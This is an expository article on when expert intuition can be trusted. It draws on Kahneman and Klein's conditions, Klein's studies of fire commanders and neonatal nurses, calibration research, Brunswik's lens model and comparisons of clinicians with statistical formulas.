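# When Expert Intuition Knows Its Own Limits

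## What it means for intuition to know its limits

Expert intuition is the ability of experienced people to judge a situation at once, without working through the evidence step by step and often without being able to name what they noticed. Research on it began in the 1940s and 1950s with chess masters and clinical psychologists, and later expanded to include firefighters, nurses, stock pickers and political forecasters. Experts in some of these occupations judge extremely well by intuition, while those in others do no better than an attentive layman, though they are often no less confident.

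A fire commander orders his crew out of a house because it feels about to collapse, and a fund manager buys a share because it feels cheap. Both have long experience and are certain, but neither can fully explain why. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) argues that the commander's intuition deserves more trust. A building about to collapse very probably gives early signs, whereas public information that could predict a share's course is unlikely to exist, because the price would already reflect it. This comparison doesn't establish whether the commander feels surer when he is right, or whether he would recognize that a fire was of a kind he had never met.

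### Terms

- An *intuitive judgement* is one that comes to mind at once, without awareness of the cues that produced it. A nurse feels that an infant is ill before she can say what is wrong.
- A *cue* is an observable feature of a situation that may indicate something not yet observed. The sound of a friend's voice on the telephone is a cue to tiredness.
- The *validity* of an environment is the stability of the relation between its cues and later events, or between its cues and the results of actions. Early signs of infection in newborns make for fairly high validity; public news about a company has almost none as a guide to its future share price.
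- *Feedback* is information about whether a judgement turned out right. For the nurse it may be a blood test that comes back later.
- *Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the share of judgements that prove right. If a forecaster announces an 80% chance of rain on a hundred days, rain should fall on about eighty of them.

This definition of an intuitive judgement does not require skill. According to *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer reserves the word for a feeling that rests on long experience, appears quickly and has an unconscious rationale, which excludes a novice's hunch. Kahneman and Klein include such hunches, among them those that come from heuristics, the mental short cuts by which people answer an easier question in place of a hard one. Their definition suits the problem of trust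 better because, on their account, people seldom know where their intuitions come from and so could not reliably tell which of their own meet the narrower definition.

### Three ways of knowing one's limits

In ordinary speech, "knowing one's limits" can mean having confidence that tracks accuracy from case to case, having an accurate view of one's overall ability, or noticing when a case lies outside one's experience. A person may do one of these without the others.

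Confidence tracks accuracy from case to case when people are surer of their correct judgements than of their wrong ones. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, treat the strength of this link as a measure of metacognition, the capacity to assess one's own thinking. Good calibration does not guarantee it. If a physician gets seventy of a hundred diagnoses right and reports 70% confidence in each, she is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence does not help identify the thirty mistakes. A colleague also gets seventy right, but he reports 95% confidence in fifty cases, of which he gets forty-five right, and 75% in the other fifty, of which he gets twenty-five right. He is overconfident in both groups, but a listener could tell from his confidence where most of the errors were. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging*, a review, distinguishes the two properties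 as calibration and sensitivity.

One common measure of sensitivity is the probability that a randomly chosen correct judgement carried more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% means the confidence was uninformative. Katyal and Fleming (2024) point out in *The future of metacognition research* that this measure also shifts with how well the person performs the task. Anyone comparing experts with novices therefore needs to allow for the difference in skill before crediting the experts with better self-knowledge.

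Katyal and Fleming call confidence in a single judgement local and beliefs about one's ability across many cases global, such as a surgeon's belief that she ranks in the top tenth of her profession. In one experiment they review, people estimated their performance at the end of each block of a perceptual task. The estimates rose and fell with their confidence during the block, and once the researchers had accounted for confidence, changes in actual accuracy no longer predicted the estimates. People seem to base their view of their own ability partly on how sure they have felt. If so, misplaced confidence in single cases will distort that view too. Katyal and Fleming say it is still unknown how outside feedback affects this process.

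People's confidence in single judgements can also differ from their confidence in their overall ability. In another study that Katyal and Fleming describe, people with stronger compulsive tendencies were more confident in single judgements but less confident in their ability overall. Otomo and Kawachi (2026), in *Confidence–performance relationships in prospective and retrospective metacognition across local and global judgments*, had 26 people decide, over 600 trials each, whether one of six striped patches stood out from the rest. Participants rated their confidence before or after the trials and received no feedback on their accuracy. Those with higher average confidence also had higher average accuracy, whichever kind of rating they gave. But people's advance ratings were not reliably higher on the trials they got right. The experiment was small and did not involve a professional task,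 but it is a clear example of people's general level of confidence being informative when their forecasts for particular occasions were not.

To notice that a case is unfamiliar, an expert must compare it with the cases they learned from. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper whose structural frame has lost its heat shielding in some unexpected way. Years of fires have given them no opportunity to learn how such a building behaves, and a great deal depends on whether they realise this. In interviews reported in *Learning experiences of adaptive experts*, specialists in geriatric medicine described this realisation as central to their expertise. They said that a doctor who has seen enough conventional cases recognises the one that fits no usual category and knows to ask for help. According to *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, Moulton and colleagues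 also regard a surgeon's ability to switch from automatic routine to effortful thought, for example on finding an anatomical anomaly during an operation, as a hallmark of medical expertise.

Direct observation shows somewhat more than interviews, which record how experts describe themselves. *The process of slowing down in clinical reasoning during ultrasound consultations* reports observations of radiologists at work and identifies the moments when they moved from near-automatic pattern detection to deliberate analysis. Most of these moments followed something unplanned, such as an unexpected feature in the image or the absence of an expected one. But a slowdown marks an oddity that the radiologist noticed, so measuring how good radiologists are at noticing oddities would also require a count of those they did not slow down for.

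Evidence for one kind of self-knowledge is thus weak evidence for the others. A chess player can use her rating to correct her view of her general strength and still not know which of today's moves was a blunder.

### Two research traditions

Klein and Kahneman came to the subject from opposite sides. Klein belongs to naturalistic decision making, a field that studies experienced people at work, mostly through observation and detailed interviews. In the 1980s he and his colleagues studied how fire commanders make decisions under time pressure, and concluded that they usually recognise the type of situation and consider a single plausible option. The field became a movement in 1989, when some thirty researchers met to compare findings on firefighters, nuclear plant controllers, military officers and others. A failure of expert judgement had helped to bring them together. In 1988 the cruiser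 USS Vincennes had shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake, and the US Navy had responded with a research programme on decisions under stress.

Kahneman and Amos Tversky founded the heuristics and biases approach, which looks for systematic errors in intuitive judgement. It grew partly out of a 1954 monograph by the psychologist Paul Meehl, who reviewed about twenty comparisons of human forecasts with simple statistical formulas and found the formulas more accurate in almost every case. In their first study, in 1969, Kahneman and Tversky asked methodologists and statisticians, including two who had written statistics textbooks, questions about sample size. The participants made poor choices because they followed their intuition and failed to apply rules they knew.

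The two traditions also measured expertise against different standards. Researchers in Klein's tradition usually accept someone as an expert if colleagues do and the reputation reflects real successes. Those in Kahneman's tradition prefer to compare the person with a formula that makes the best possible use of the same information. An experienced clinician can outperform every novice and still do worse than the formula. Much of the apparent conflict between the traditions comes from such cases and from the choice of occupations to study.

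Kahneman proposed that he and Klein look together for the boundary between good and bad intuition. He called the method adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree commit to working towards a joint answer instead of exchanging hostile critiques. Klein, in *Conversations With Kahneman* (2024), dates the start of the work to 2004. Kahneman, in his 2022 lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, recalled six or seven years of effort and objections to the collaboration from colleagues on both sides. The paper appeared in 2009 with the subtitle "A Failure to Disagree". Kahneman had insisted on the subtitle, which Klein considers somewhat misleading "because we disagreed all the time". Kahneman said that they agreed on the boundaries but "did not really agree", since Klein still admired expert intuition while he remained critical of it.

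Conditions that two people with such opposite inclinations both accept deserve more weight than a statement by either alone. But the conditions are a synthesis of existing research and personal experience, and the two ran no joint experiment to test them. They also readily acknowledged that earlier writers had anticipated many of their conclusions.

### The conditions of 2009

Kahneman and Klein first require an environment of high validity, meaning one with stable relationships between objectively identifiable cues and subsequent events, or between cues and the outcomes of possible actions. The cues must exist, but the expert need not be able to state them. The expert must also have had an adequate opportunity to learn them, through prolonged practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Klein named two conditions in an interview with McKinsey Quarterly and Kahneman named three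 in his lecture, but the only difference seems to be that Kahneman counted practice and feedback separately.

Each condition is necessary. Kahneman and Klein expect people of sufficient talent to develop skilled intuition eventually if the environment offers valid cues and good feedback. They do not quantify how valid the environment must be, how long the practice or how fast the feedback, so their conditions work well for clear cases but leave a wide middle ground to judgement. Klein told the interviewers that most corporate decisions fall into this middle ground and that executives should still listen to their intuitions there. Kahneman was warier, especially of intuitions about unique or nearly unique problems.

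An outsider can check these conditions without asking the expert how sure he feels. In *Don't Blink! The Hazards of Confidence* (2011), Kahneman advised anyone deciding whether to believe a professional to ask whether the environment is regular enough to allow prediction and whether the professional has had an adequate chance to learn its regularities. He was willing to believe an expert who admits to uncertainty, but not to take high confidence at face value.

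### Two claims about confidence

That advice rests on Kahneman and Klein's claim that there is "no subjective marker" by which people could tell a correct intuition from one produced by a poor heuristic. Confidence often depends on how coherent the information is, regardless of its quality, and Kahneman calls the resulting unjustified certainty the illusion of validity. He and Klein therefore consider subjective confidence an unreliable indication that a judgement is valid. They say explicitly that this applies to experts too, and they cite experimental work in support.

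The same paper gives a more favourable account of weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists, who typically resist requests for judgements outside their area of competence. Structural engineers know when to refer a question to a chemical engineer, and forecasters know that colleagues elsewhere understand the weather there better. The authors write that people in professions with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error "appear to appreciate the boundaries of ...".

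The paper indicates how the two claims are compatible up to a point. An expert who spots an anomaly detects a broken pattern in the outside world, a kind of skill that experience trains. To tell a sound intuition from a faulty one, the expert would have to detect a pattern in his own thinking, and Kahneman and Klein doubt that people are skilled at this. So a forecaster may decline to predict the weather in an unfamiliar valley and still not know which of her routine forecasts will be wrong.

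Some tension remains. Kahneman and Klein also argue that most professionals have real skill in some of their tasks and none in others, and have difficulty finding the boundary. Kahneman repeated the point to McKinsey Quarterly, saying that experts "don't know exactly where the boundaries of their expertise are". This is hard to reconcile with engineers and forecasters recognizing their limits, unless their professions are special in some way.

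There is little evidence that they are special. The favourable claim rests on Klein's observation of the experts he had studied, with no citation or measurement of calibration. An engineer who turns down a question may be showing self-knowledge, or may be following professional rules and avoiding blame; the authors suggest that personal risk plays a part. Other research has measured calibration in one of the professions, weather forecasting. A 1981 review for the US Office of Naval Research, in the summary reproduced by Daily Speculations' *Calibration of Probabilities* (2023), rated weather forecasters "quite well calibrated" and noted that they typically had several years of experience in assessing probabilities. This supports Klein's side, but only for forecasts within their field by people who practise stating how sure they are, which few fire commanders or nurses have occasion to do.

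It is uncertain whether the conditions that make an expert's judgement trustworthy also make the expert's confidence trustworthy. They might, because rapid and unequivocal feedback shows people which of their judgements were wrong, and someone who remembers how sure they felt about each one could also learn when to doubt themselves. But a person can become very good at the task without ever learning this.

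## How experience becomes an immediate judgement: firefighters and nurses

Whether experts can learn when to doubt an intuition depends partly on how the intuition arises. Kahneman and Klein both accept an explanation that Herbert Simon, an economist and cognitive psychologist, gave in 1992: intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A feature of the situation serves as a cue that calls up information the expert has stored in memory, and that information contains the answer.

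Kahneman and Klein value this definition because it removes the mystery from intuition. A nurse who recognises that an infant is gravely ill is doing much the same thing as a small child telling a dog from a cat. On this view, experts judge quickly by drawing on what they have stored in memory. The first good evidence for this came from chess.

### Chess masters and the random board

In work first published in 1946, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had chess masters think aloud while they chose a move in a realistic position. The possible sequences of moves run into billions, but masters quickly came up with a few very good moves, as Larrick and Feiler relate in *Expertise in Decision Making* (2015). Novices considered more moves and had less sense of which were promising. Mediocre players often never thought of the best move, so masters had an advantage before they began comparing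 moves.

In 1973 William Chase and Simon tested whether memory could explain this. They briefly showed players a chess position and then had them recall it. Masters recalled positions from real games more accurately than novices, but did no better than them when the pieces were placed at random. The random positions served as a control, because a generally superior visual memory would have helped with them too. Chase and Simon concluded that masters see a position as a handful of familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks, while novices see many separate pieces. They estimated that a master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, and that a strong player needs about ten years of serious play to learn them.

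Neil Charness found in 1976 that giving chess players a demanding task after a brief look at a position did not harm their recall, which suggests that they had already connected the position with long-term memory. Fernand Gobet and Simon proposed in 1996 that masters combine chunks into larger templates covering the whole board.

The recall experiment measures memory for positions, not the ability to choose good moves. Larrick and Feiler regard the masters' recall as a by-product of understanding how games develop. The experiment supports the claim that masters have stored patterns. It cannot establish that these patterns bring good moves to mind, although that idea fits de Groot's observations.

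Larrick and Feiler also describe an experiment on skin diseases that comes closer to professional judgement. Kulatunga-Moruzi and colleagues (2004) gave doctors either a photograph of a skin condition, a written list of every feature visible in it, or the list followed by the photograph. Junior doctors diagnosed more accurately when they read the list before seeing the photograph. Family doctors and dermatologists did worse with the list, even when the photograph followed. Only some of the listed features were relevant, and the experienced doctors seem to have picked those out better by looking in their usual way.

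### What the fire commanders reported

The fire commanders whom Klein studied in the 1980s had far less time to decide than a chess player. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, report interviews with 26 officers who had at least 12 years of experience and 23 on average. The officers described 32 incidents: 29 fires, two rescues and one gas leak. The researchers asked for difficult or unusual incidents because they thought officers would remember these best and, if they ever struggled to choose between options, would have done so in these cases.

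Each interview took about two hours. The officer first told the whole story without interruption. The interviewers then drew up a timeline and went through the story again, asking at each decision what he had seen and known, what else he had considered, and what a less experienced officer might have done. To avoid prompting officers to say they had acted on instinct, the interviewers looked first for signs of deliberate choice and asked about other explanations only when they found none.

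Researchers developed this kind of interview into the critical decision method and have since used it in many occupations. Burke and Hendry, in *Decision making on the London incident ground*, applied it to officers of the London Fire Brigade. A review of nursing research, *The Critical Decision Method in Uncovering the Cognitive Work of Nursing*, found 11 articles from eight studies that used the method.

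Klein and his co-authors had predicted that commanders under pressure would compare just two options, and they considered this a radical idea, since the standard theories had people comparing many. It turned out to be too cautious. The interviews yielded 156 decision points:

| How the officer arrived at the action | Pumping station fire | All other incidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised a familiar kind of situation | 10 | 117 | 127 |
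| Compared two or more options | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Devised a new option for an unfamiliar problem | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Total | 22 | 134 | 156 |

Officers compared options at fewer than 12% of the decision points and relied on recognition at 81%. By their own estimates, they made 78% of the decisions in under a minute.

The percentages depend on what counts as a decision. Klein and colleagues counted every moment when at least two actions were possible, even if the officer had not thought of both. When an officer could name no alternative, the researchers asked what a foolish novice might have done, and sometimes suggested an alternative themselves. In many of the 127 decisions, the officer had not felt that he was choosing, so 81% is not the share of hard choices that experts settle by recognition.

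At the pumping station fire, a huge oil tank had ruptured and caught fire in midwinter, and the crews from six small towns had never seen anything like it. They argued for two days over what to do and spent the third planning. One commander recalled that "our heads were like stone". The fire was contained after a week, largely thanks to consultants who had experience of such fires and saw at once what was needed. Officers compared options or devised new ones at 12 of the 22 decision points there, against 17 of 134 elsewhere. We would expect this difference if rapid decisions depend on a stock of familiar cases. But the crews also had more time and decided in groups, and either could have led to more deliberation.

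The researchers were surprised by how rarely officers recalled a particular earlier incident. They found only three such cases, which appear under recognition in the table. In one, a commander saw a billboard above a burning roof, remembered another that had fallen, and moved the crowd back. Otherwise, hundreds of house fires seemed to have merged into a general idea of a house fire, which Klein and colleagues call a prototype. That would help explain why experts struggle to account for their judgements, since they have no single case to point to. At a chemical fire, a chief had to judge when the storage tanks had cooled enough for his crew to switch from water to foam. He could list some cues, such as the heat waves rising from the tanks and the sound of water hitting them, but could not explain how he combined them: "I know when the tanks are cool enough but I couldn't tell you".

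### The recognition-primed decision model

Klein and colleagues turned these findings into the recognition-primed decision model, which has four steps:

1. The commander recognises the situation as one of a familiar type, from its cues, his goals and his understanding of what is causing what.
2. The type brings with it expectations about what will happen next and a typical action. Where there are several usual actions, the most typical comes to mind first.
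3. If he has time and something about the case is unusual, he imagines carrying out the action and looks for what could go wrong.
4. If the action works in his imagination, he orders it. If it has a flaw he tries to modify it, and if he cannot, he drops it and takes up the next.

ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025) adds that a flaw may also lead him to reassess the situation. He never compares two options side by side. This works only if the first option is usually a good one. According to Gary Klein's *Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, a short summary on his website, the most critical claim is that experienced people can generate a plausible option first.

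The model also fills a gap in Simon's earlier work. Simon argued in 1955 that people generally settle for a good enough option instead of searching for the best one, but he did not explain how they find a workable option without first listing many. According to Klein and colleagues, experts can do so because recognition brings one to mind.

A fire in an apartment building in December 1981 illustrates the steps. The captain arrived about five minutes after a caller reported a fire in the basement. He knew this type of four-storey brick building, and he saw no smoke or flames from the front. In the basement, he found the clothes chute on fire. He recognised this as a fire climbing a vertical shaft, which firefighters usually attack from above, so he planned to send a hose to the second floor. He assumed the fire was still low in the building because the call had come in early and his crew had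 been quick. He did not consider evacuating the building.

His expectations soon proved wrong, as one crew after another reported that the fire had already passed the first, second and third floors. From the front of the building he saw flames rolling along the ceiling of the fourth-floor landing. He pictured how the fire must have climbed the chute to the top and spread along the corridor, and recognized that he could not contain it without great risk to the residents. He immediately switched from fighting the fire to getting people out, sent a crew to search the fourth floor and called for reinforcements. He worked out where to use them only after the call. His own crews' hoses were at the back of the building and full of water, and he judged that moving them would take longer than waiting for new crews. About twenty people left the building safely, and the crews contained the fire in about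 an hour.

So the captain made his first judgement as readily as the later one, but it was wrong about how far the fire had climbed. The researchers described his first assessment as incomplete and his early corrections as "too little, too late". The account does not record how sure he had been.

A rescue from a highway overpass shows the third step more clearly. A woman lay semi-conscious, face down, across the metal supports of a road sign. The lieutenant first thought of the standard rescue harness, but it fastens from the front, and he pictured his crew endangering her and themselves as they turned her over. He thought fastening it from behind would severely strain her back, and tests the next day confirmed this. He rejected a second standard device because it also attached from the front, and he couldn't think of a simple way to adapt it. He then thought of the belt that firefighters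 use to secure themselves to ladders. All this took him less than a minute. But the belt was made to fit over a firefighter's heavy coat, and the woman slipped through it. Luckily, a ladder crew just below caught her. The lieutenant realised only afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists.

His mental simulation revealed the danger to her back but not the problem with the belt's size. He could not test the rope because it never came to mind.

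The study also contains a case like the one at the start of this reference. A captain was spraying water on what looked like the source of a house fire, but the water had little effect, and the room was unusually hot and quiet. He ordered his men out without knowing why, and the floor collapsed shortly afterwards. The main fire was in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues suggest instead that he reacted to a mismatch, because heat, noise and the effect of water go together in an ordinary fire. Their explanation is plausible, and it extends the model from recognising familiar situations to noticing unfamiliar ones. But he described the event ten years later, when he already knew about the basement and the collapse.

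### Nurses who sensed infection early

In 1993, Crandall and Getchell-Reiter published a similar study of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit. Kahneman and Klein report that these nurses could detect life-threatening infections in newborns before blood tests came back positive, but at first could not explain how. Interviews about particular cases revealed a range of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so the nurses could hardly have been repeating what they had learned about adult patients.

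This is stronger evidence than the fire stories in one respect, because a blood test measures the infant's condition without depending on anyone's memory or opinion. The nurses' knowledge could also be taught. Crandall and a colleague confirmed the cues with nurses at another hospital and developed a training programme for new nurses, which many hospitals have since received.

However, we cannot tell from the interviews how often the nurses were right. Suppose a nurse feels uneasy about twenty infants and five of them turn out to have an infection. An interviewer who asks for memorable cases may hear about those five and never about the other fifteen. Measuring the nurses' accuracy would require a record of every alarm, made before the test results, and of the infections for which no nurse raised one. According to the grant database Grantome, the plan was to have experienced and novice nurses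 evaluate a profile drawn from the interviews. Agreement among these nurses would make it more likely that the cues are real, but it would not show how often nurses' alarms are correct.

### How far to trust the interviews

Klein and colleagues acknowledged the limits of their evidence. They said the interviews had helped them generate new hypotheses, and did not present the evidence as firm support for the model. Analysing one incident took three to seven hours, so they never had two people code the same incidents independently to see whether they agreed. All the officers were experienced, so most of what the report says about novices comes from experts' guesses or the researchers' own inferences. The researchers studied how officers made decisions and did not assess whether those decisions were correct.

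The officers may have misremembered some incidents. Nineteen of the 32 had happened within the previous year, but four were more than five years old. Even officers who remembered an incident well may not have known how they reached a decision. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had argued from laboratory experiments that people are often unaware of what influenced their responses. Klein and colleagues replied that they had asked officers to recreate what they saw, heard and thought at a given moment, rather than simply asking why they acted. They added that officers firmly denied having weighed alternatives, even when the interviewers suggested some. These denials are a fair answer to the charge that officers were trying to please the interviewers, but they do not prove that the officers had noticed everything that went on in their minds.

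Researchers also have to decide who counts as an expert. The fire study relied on rank and long service, and some departments chose the officers themselves. *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills* (Miletello, 1995), another study of neonatal nurses, used 14 experts nominated by their managers. Larrick and Feiler warn that an astrologer can reason coherently and impress people without predicting anything, and they prefer to call someone an expert only if their performance is reliably superior. Naturalistic researchers can reply that firefighters who say a fire would have spread less under another commander are judging outcomes, although not with numbers. Kahneman and Klein consider such judgements good enough to separate highly competent people from mediocre ones with equal experience, which is all that most of these studies need. This seems right for fires, where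 everyone can see what burned, but such judgements don't show which of a good commander's decisions were mistakes.

Researchers have also tested the model by other means. In *Protocol Analysis of Expert/Novice Command Decision Making during Simulated Fire Ground Incidents*, Calderwood, Crandall and Baynes studied expert and novice commanders in simulated fires. Unlike interviews about past incidents, a simulation can present everyone with the same fire. Kahneman and Klein also mention two laboratory tests of how people generate options, one with skilled chess players by Klein and others in 1995 and one by Johnson and Raab in 2003. Chess is useful here because a researcher can record the first move a player thinks of and have it graded. Kahneman and Klein report that researchers have replicated the model in military command, system design and the management of offshore oil installations. These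 studies make it more credible that experienced people commonly work with one option at a time, but researchers need to measure separately how good that option is in each occupation.

### Accuracy explained, confidence left open

Recognition explains well how an expert can judge quickly and correctly without being able to say why. It explains fast errors equally well, such as the one the captain made at the clothes chute, because a mistaken match also produces an immediate answer. How often the answer is right depends on the cues and practice that Kahneman and Klein require.

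The model has no step that determines how sure the expert will feel. A close match might feel more certain than a loose one, in which case confidence would track accuracy to the extent that close matches are more often correct. The interviews cannot settle this, because measuring calibration would have required the officers' confidence in each decision and a verdict on whether it was correct. The interviewers' guide for the fire study included a question about how confident the officer had been in his information (low, medium or high), but the results include no tally of the replies.

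Someone who compares two options may notice that they are nearly equal and conclude that the choice could easily be wrong. An officer who thinks of only one action, as the model describes, gets no such warning and has to rely on his mental simulation or on events to reveal a mistake.

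## How regular the environment must be

A fire commander who thinks of only one action needs it to be a good one, which is possible only if the cues he sees are related to what the fire will do next. Kahneman and Klein did not quantify this relation, but other psychologists had been measuring something close to validity since the 1960s, using a method that separates the judge's shortcomings from the unpredictability of the task.

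### The lens model

The method goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who set out his lens model in 1952. A doctor judging whether a patient has pneumonia cannot see the disease itself, so she combines cues such as fever and cough into a judgement. The cues stand between her and the disease like a lens, and her judgement is accurate to the extent that the way she uses them matches how they actually relate to the disease.

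Several papers in 1964 turned this picture into mathematics, which Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, explain in its standard form. For each of many cases, researchers record the cues, the person's judgement and the outcome. They then fit two weighted sums of the same cues, one that comes as close as possible to the outcomes and one that comes as close as possible to the judgements:

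outcome = b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + error

judgement = w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + error

Each X is a cue. The b's show how much each cue matters in the environment, and the w's how much it matters to the judge. The lens model equation connects the two sums:

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

All five terms are correlations, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

- *r* is accuracy, the correlation between the judgements and the outcomes.
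- *Re* is the predictability of the environment, the correlation between the outcomes and the sum that fits them best.
- *Rs* is the consistency of the judge, the correlation between the judgements and the sum that fits them best.
- *G* is the match of cue weights, the correlation between the predictions of the two sums. It is high when the judge gives each cue roughly the importance it deserves.
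- *C* is the correlation between the two errors. It rises above zero when the judge picks up something valid that the researchers left out, or combines the cues in a valid way that a simple sum cannot express.

If C is zero, accuracy is just G × Re × Rs. None of these can exceed 1, so no judge can then be more accurate than the environment is predictable. Two invented judges show how much this matters:

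| | Regular environment | Irregular environment |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability of the environment (Re) | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Consistency of the judge (Rs) | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Match of cue weights (G) | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| Accuracy of the judge (G × Re × Rs) | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy of a model of the judge (G × Re) | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Accuracy of the best weighted sum (Re) | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The first judge has a few small faults and would gain little from correcting them. The second judge weighs the cues badly and applies her weights inconsistently, but even if she chose the best weights and applied them with perfect consistency, her accuracy would be only 0.3.

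The equation has no term for confidence. A judge could be perfectly consistent in using cues that predict nothing, and she couldn't tell this from her judgements alone, because Re depends on the outcomes. The equation also measures accuracy as a correlation, which ignores constant errors. A doctor who overestimates every patient's risk by twenty points gets the same correlation as she would without the error, although her calibration is much worse.

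### Replacing judges with models of themselves

The fifth row of the table gives the accuracy of a formula that applies the judge's own weights the same way every time. Its consistency is 1, so Rs drops out of the product. The weights come only from the judge's past judgements, not from the outcomes. Psychologists call replacing the judge with this formula "bootstrapping", because judges seem to pull themselves up by their own bootstraps.

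Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, compared clinicians with models of their judgments. As Kahneman and Klein describe the study, 29 clinicians looked at personality test profiles from 861 patients and judged whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. Others had independently assigned each patient to one of these categories. Goldberg estimated how much weight each clinician gave to each of the test's 11 scales, used those weights to model the clinician's judgments, and then had the clinicians and models judge new cases. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on.

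This result is strange because each model had only its clinician to learn from. The only plausible explanation, according to Kahneman and Klein, is that human judgements contain a lot of noise. People who see the same case information on two occasions often reach different conclusions. The model keeps the clinician's general policy and drops the variation from one occasion to the next.

But a consistent judge can also have a low Rs. Suppose a doctor always worries about a fever if the patient has recently had surgery, and never otherwise. A weighted sum of fever and surgery cannot reproduce this rule exactly, so her Rs will be below 1. If her rule is good, C will be above zero, and a linear model of her judgments would lose part of what she knows. Bootstrapping improves accuracy when the benefit of removing noise is greater than the harm from losing this knowledge.

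### What the lens studies found

Karelaia and Hogarth collected 78 works from 1954 to 2006 that reported lens model statistics. These covered 259 task environments and almost 320,000 judgements.

| Mean value | All environments | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (r) | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Predictability of the environment (Re) | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Consistency of the judge (Rs) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
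| Match of cue weights (G) | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Residual term (C) | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy of a model of the judge (G × Re) | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.51 |

These means come from a working paper. The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 environments, so its values may differ a little.

On average, models were more accurate than the judges they copied (0.64 against 0.55), but this advantage almost disappeared for experts. Experts also had by far the highest C, which suggests that they were using knowledge the researchers' models did not capture. Karelaia and Hogarth suggest this may be why bootstrapping improves less on experienced judges. However, only 27 of the environments involved experts.

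In the table, experts also seem no more accurate than novices, but the two groups mostly faced different tasks, and the experts' tasks were less predictable. After adjusting for predictability and for C, Karelaia and Hogarth found experts more consistent than novices but no better at weighting the cues and no more accurate overall. The adjustment for C is questionable because if experts have special knowledge, it should appear partly as a high C, which the adjustment removes from the comparison.

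Predictability mattered less than the 2009 conditions might suggest. Across environments, accuracy had a correlation of 0.40 with the environment's predictability (Re), 0.52 with the judge's consistency (Rs) and 0.77 with how well the judge weighted the cues (G). Judges weighted cues about as well in noisy environments as in predictable ones. But most of the studies were laboratory experiments, often with two or three cues that the researchers supplied, and the average environment was highly predictable. The studies therefore provide little evidence about environments with a predictability near zero, where the equation implies that judges can achieve almost no accuracy whatever they do. In the field studies, but not the laboratory ones, judges were more consistent where the environment was more predictable (a correlation of 0.52).

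The match also depended on the number of cues, averaging 0.88 with two or three cues and 0.71 with more than three. In tasks with more than three cues, people were more accurate when they had to find the cues themselves (0.62) than when researchers supplied them (0.46). Similarly, the dermatologists diagnosed better from a photograph than from a complete list of its features.

*A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, a later analysis of 31 studies, criticises earlier analyses for not correcting for measurement error and other artefacts of study design, which may have distorted their estimates of how much studies differ and their conclusions about why. Measurement error also affects how Re should be interpreted. If hospital records misstate some diagnoses, even the best formula will appear to get those cases wrong, and the environment will look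 less regular than it is.

### People against formulas

Bootstrapping fits a formula to a person's judgments, but most comparisons of people with formulas, including many in Meehl's 1954 review, use a formula fitted to actual outcomes, as in the last row of the table of invented judges. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of this kind on human health and behaviour. The formula was clearly better in 63 of them and the clinicians in 8, while 65 showed no clear difference. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate.

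Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, also drew on 136 studies and concluded that the mechanical method is almost invariably equal or superior. That fairly describes 128 of the 136 results, but about half of the 128 were ties. A hospital could reasonably prefer the formula because of these ties, since it may well be cheaper, but they are not evidence that the clinicians lacked skill.

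Kahneman and Klein reject the idea that these studies prove people inept. The tasks were mostly noisy or very complex, such as predicting suicide attempts, job turnover or the length of a psychiatric stay, and the formulas were often wrong as well. Kahneman and Klein know of no study of this kind in which clinicians missed a highly valid cue that the formula used. They argue that people given enough experience and rapid feedback will find simple, valid cues, unless the feedback misleads them. Formulas have an advantage when the cues are weak, because statistical analysis is better at finding such cues and a formula applies them the same way every time.

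Consistency may matter more than finding the ideal weights. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* discusses formulas with unit weights, which count every cue equally, and applies one to the choice of a bullet for the Denver police. Karelaia and Hogarth also describe equal weighting as a good default. If such a crude formula does well, its success can hardly come from a subtle understanding of the task.

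In the invented cases above, a model of the judge adds about 0.09 to accuracy in the regular environment and 0.07 in the irregular one. Relative to the judge's own accuracy, however, the gain is larger in the irregular environment, at two thirds compared with a ninth. Karelaia and Hogarth also found that the absolute gain from bootstrapping was larger in more predictable environments, as well as when judges were less consistent.

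Formulas can also outperform people when the environment is extremely regular. Kahneman and Klein give the example of automatic trains at airports, where a person's main weakness is an occasional lapse of attention. So a formula outperforming people does not by itself show that an environment has low validity.

In many occupations no one could build the formula in the first place. According to Kahneman and Klein, it requires:

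- confidence that the list of variables is adequate,
- an outcome that one can measure reliably,
- a body of similar cases,
- enough benefit to justify the cost, and
- conditions that are unlikely to change and make the formula obsolete.

Lenders can meet these requirements, and formulas have largely replaced loan officers. A fire commander who must decide in under a minute whether a floor will hold has no such formula. Grove and colleagues looked only at human outcomes, so their count doesn't cover his judgment.

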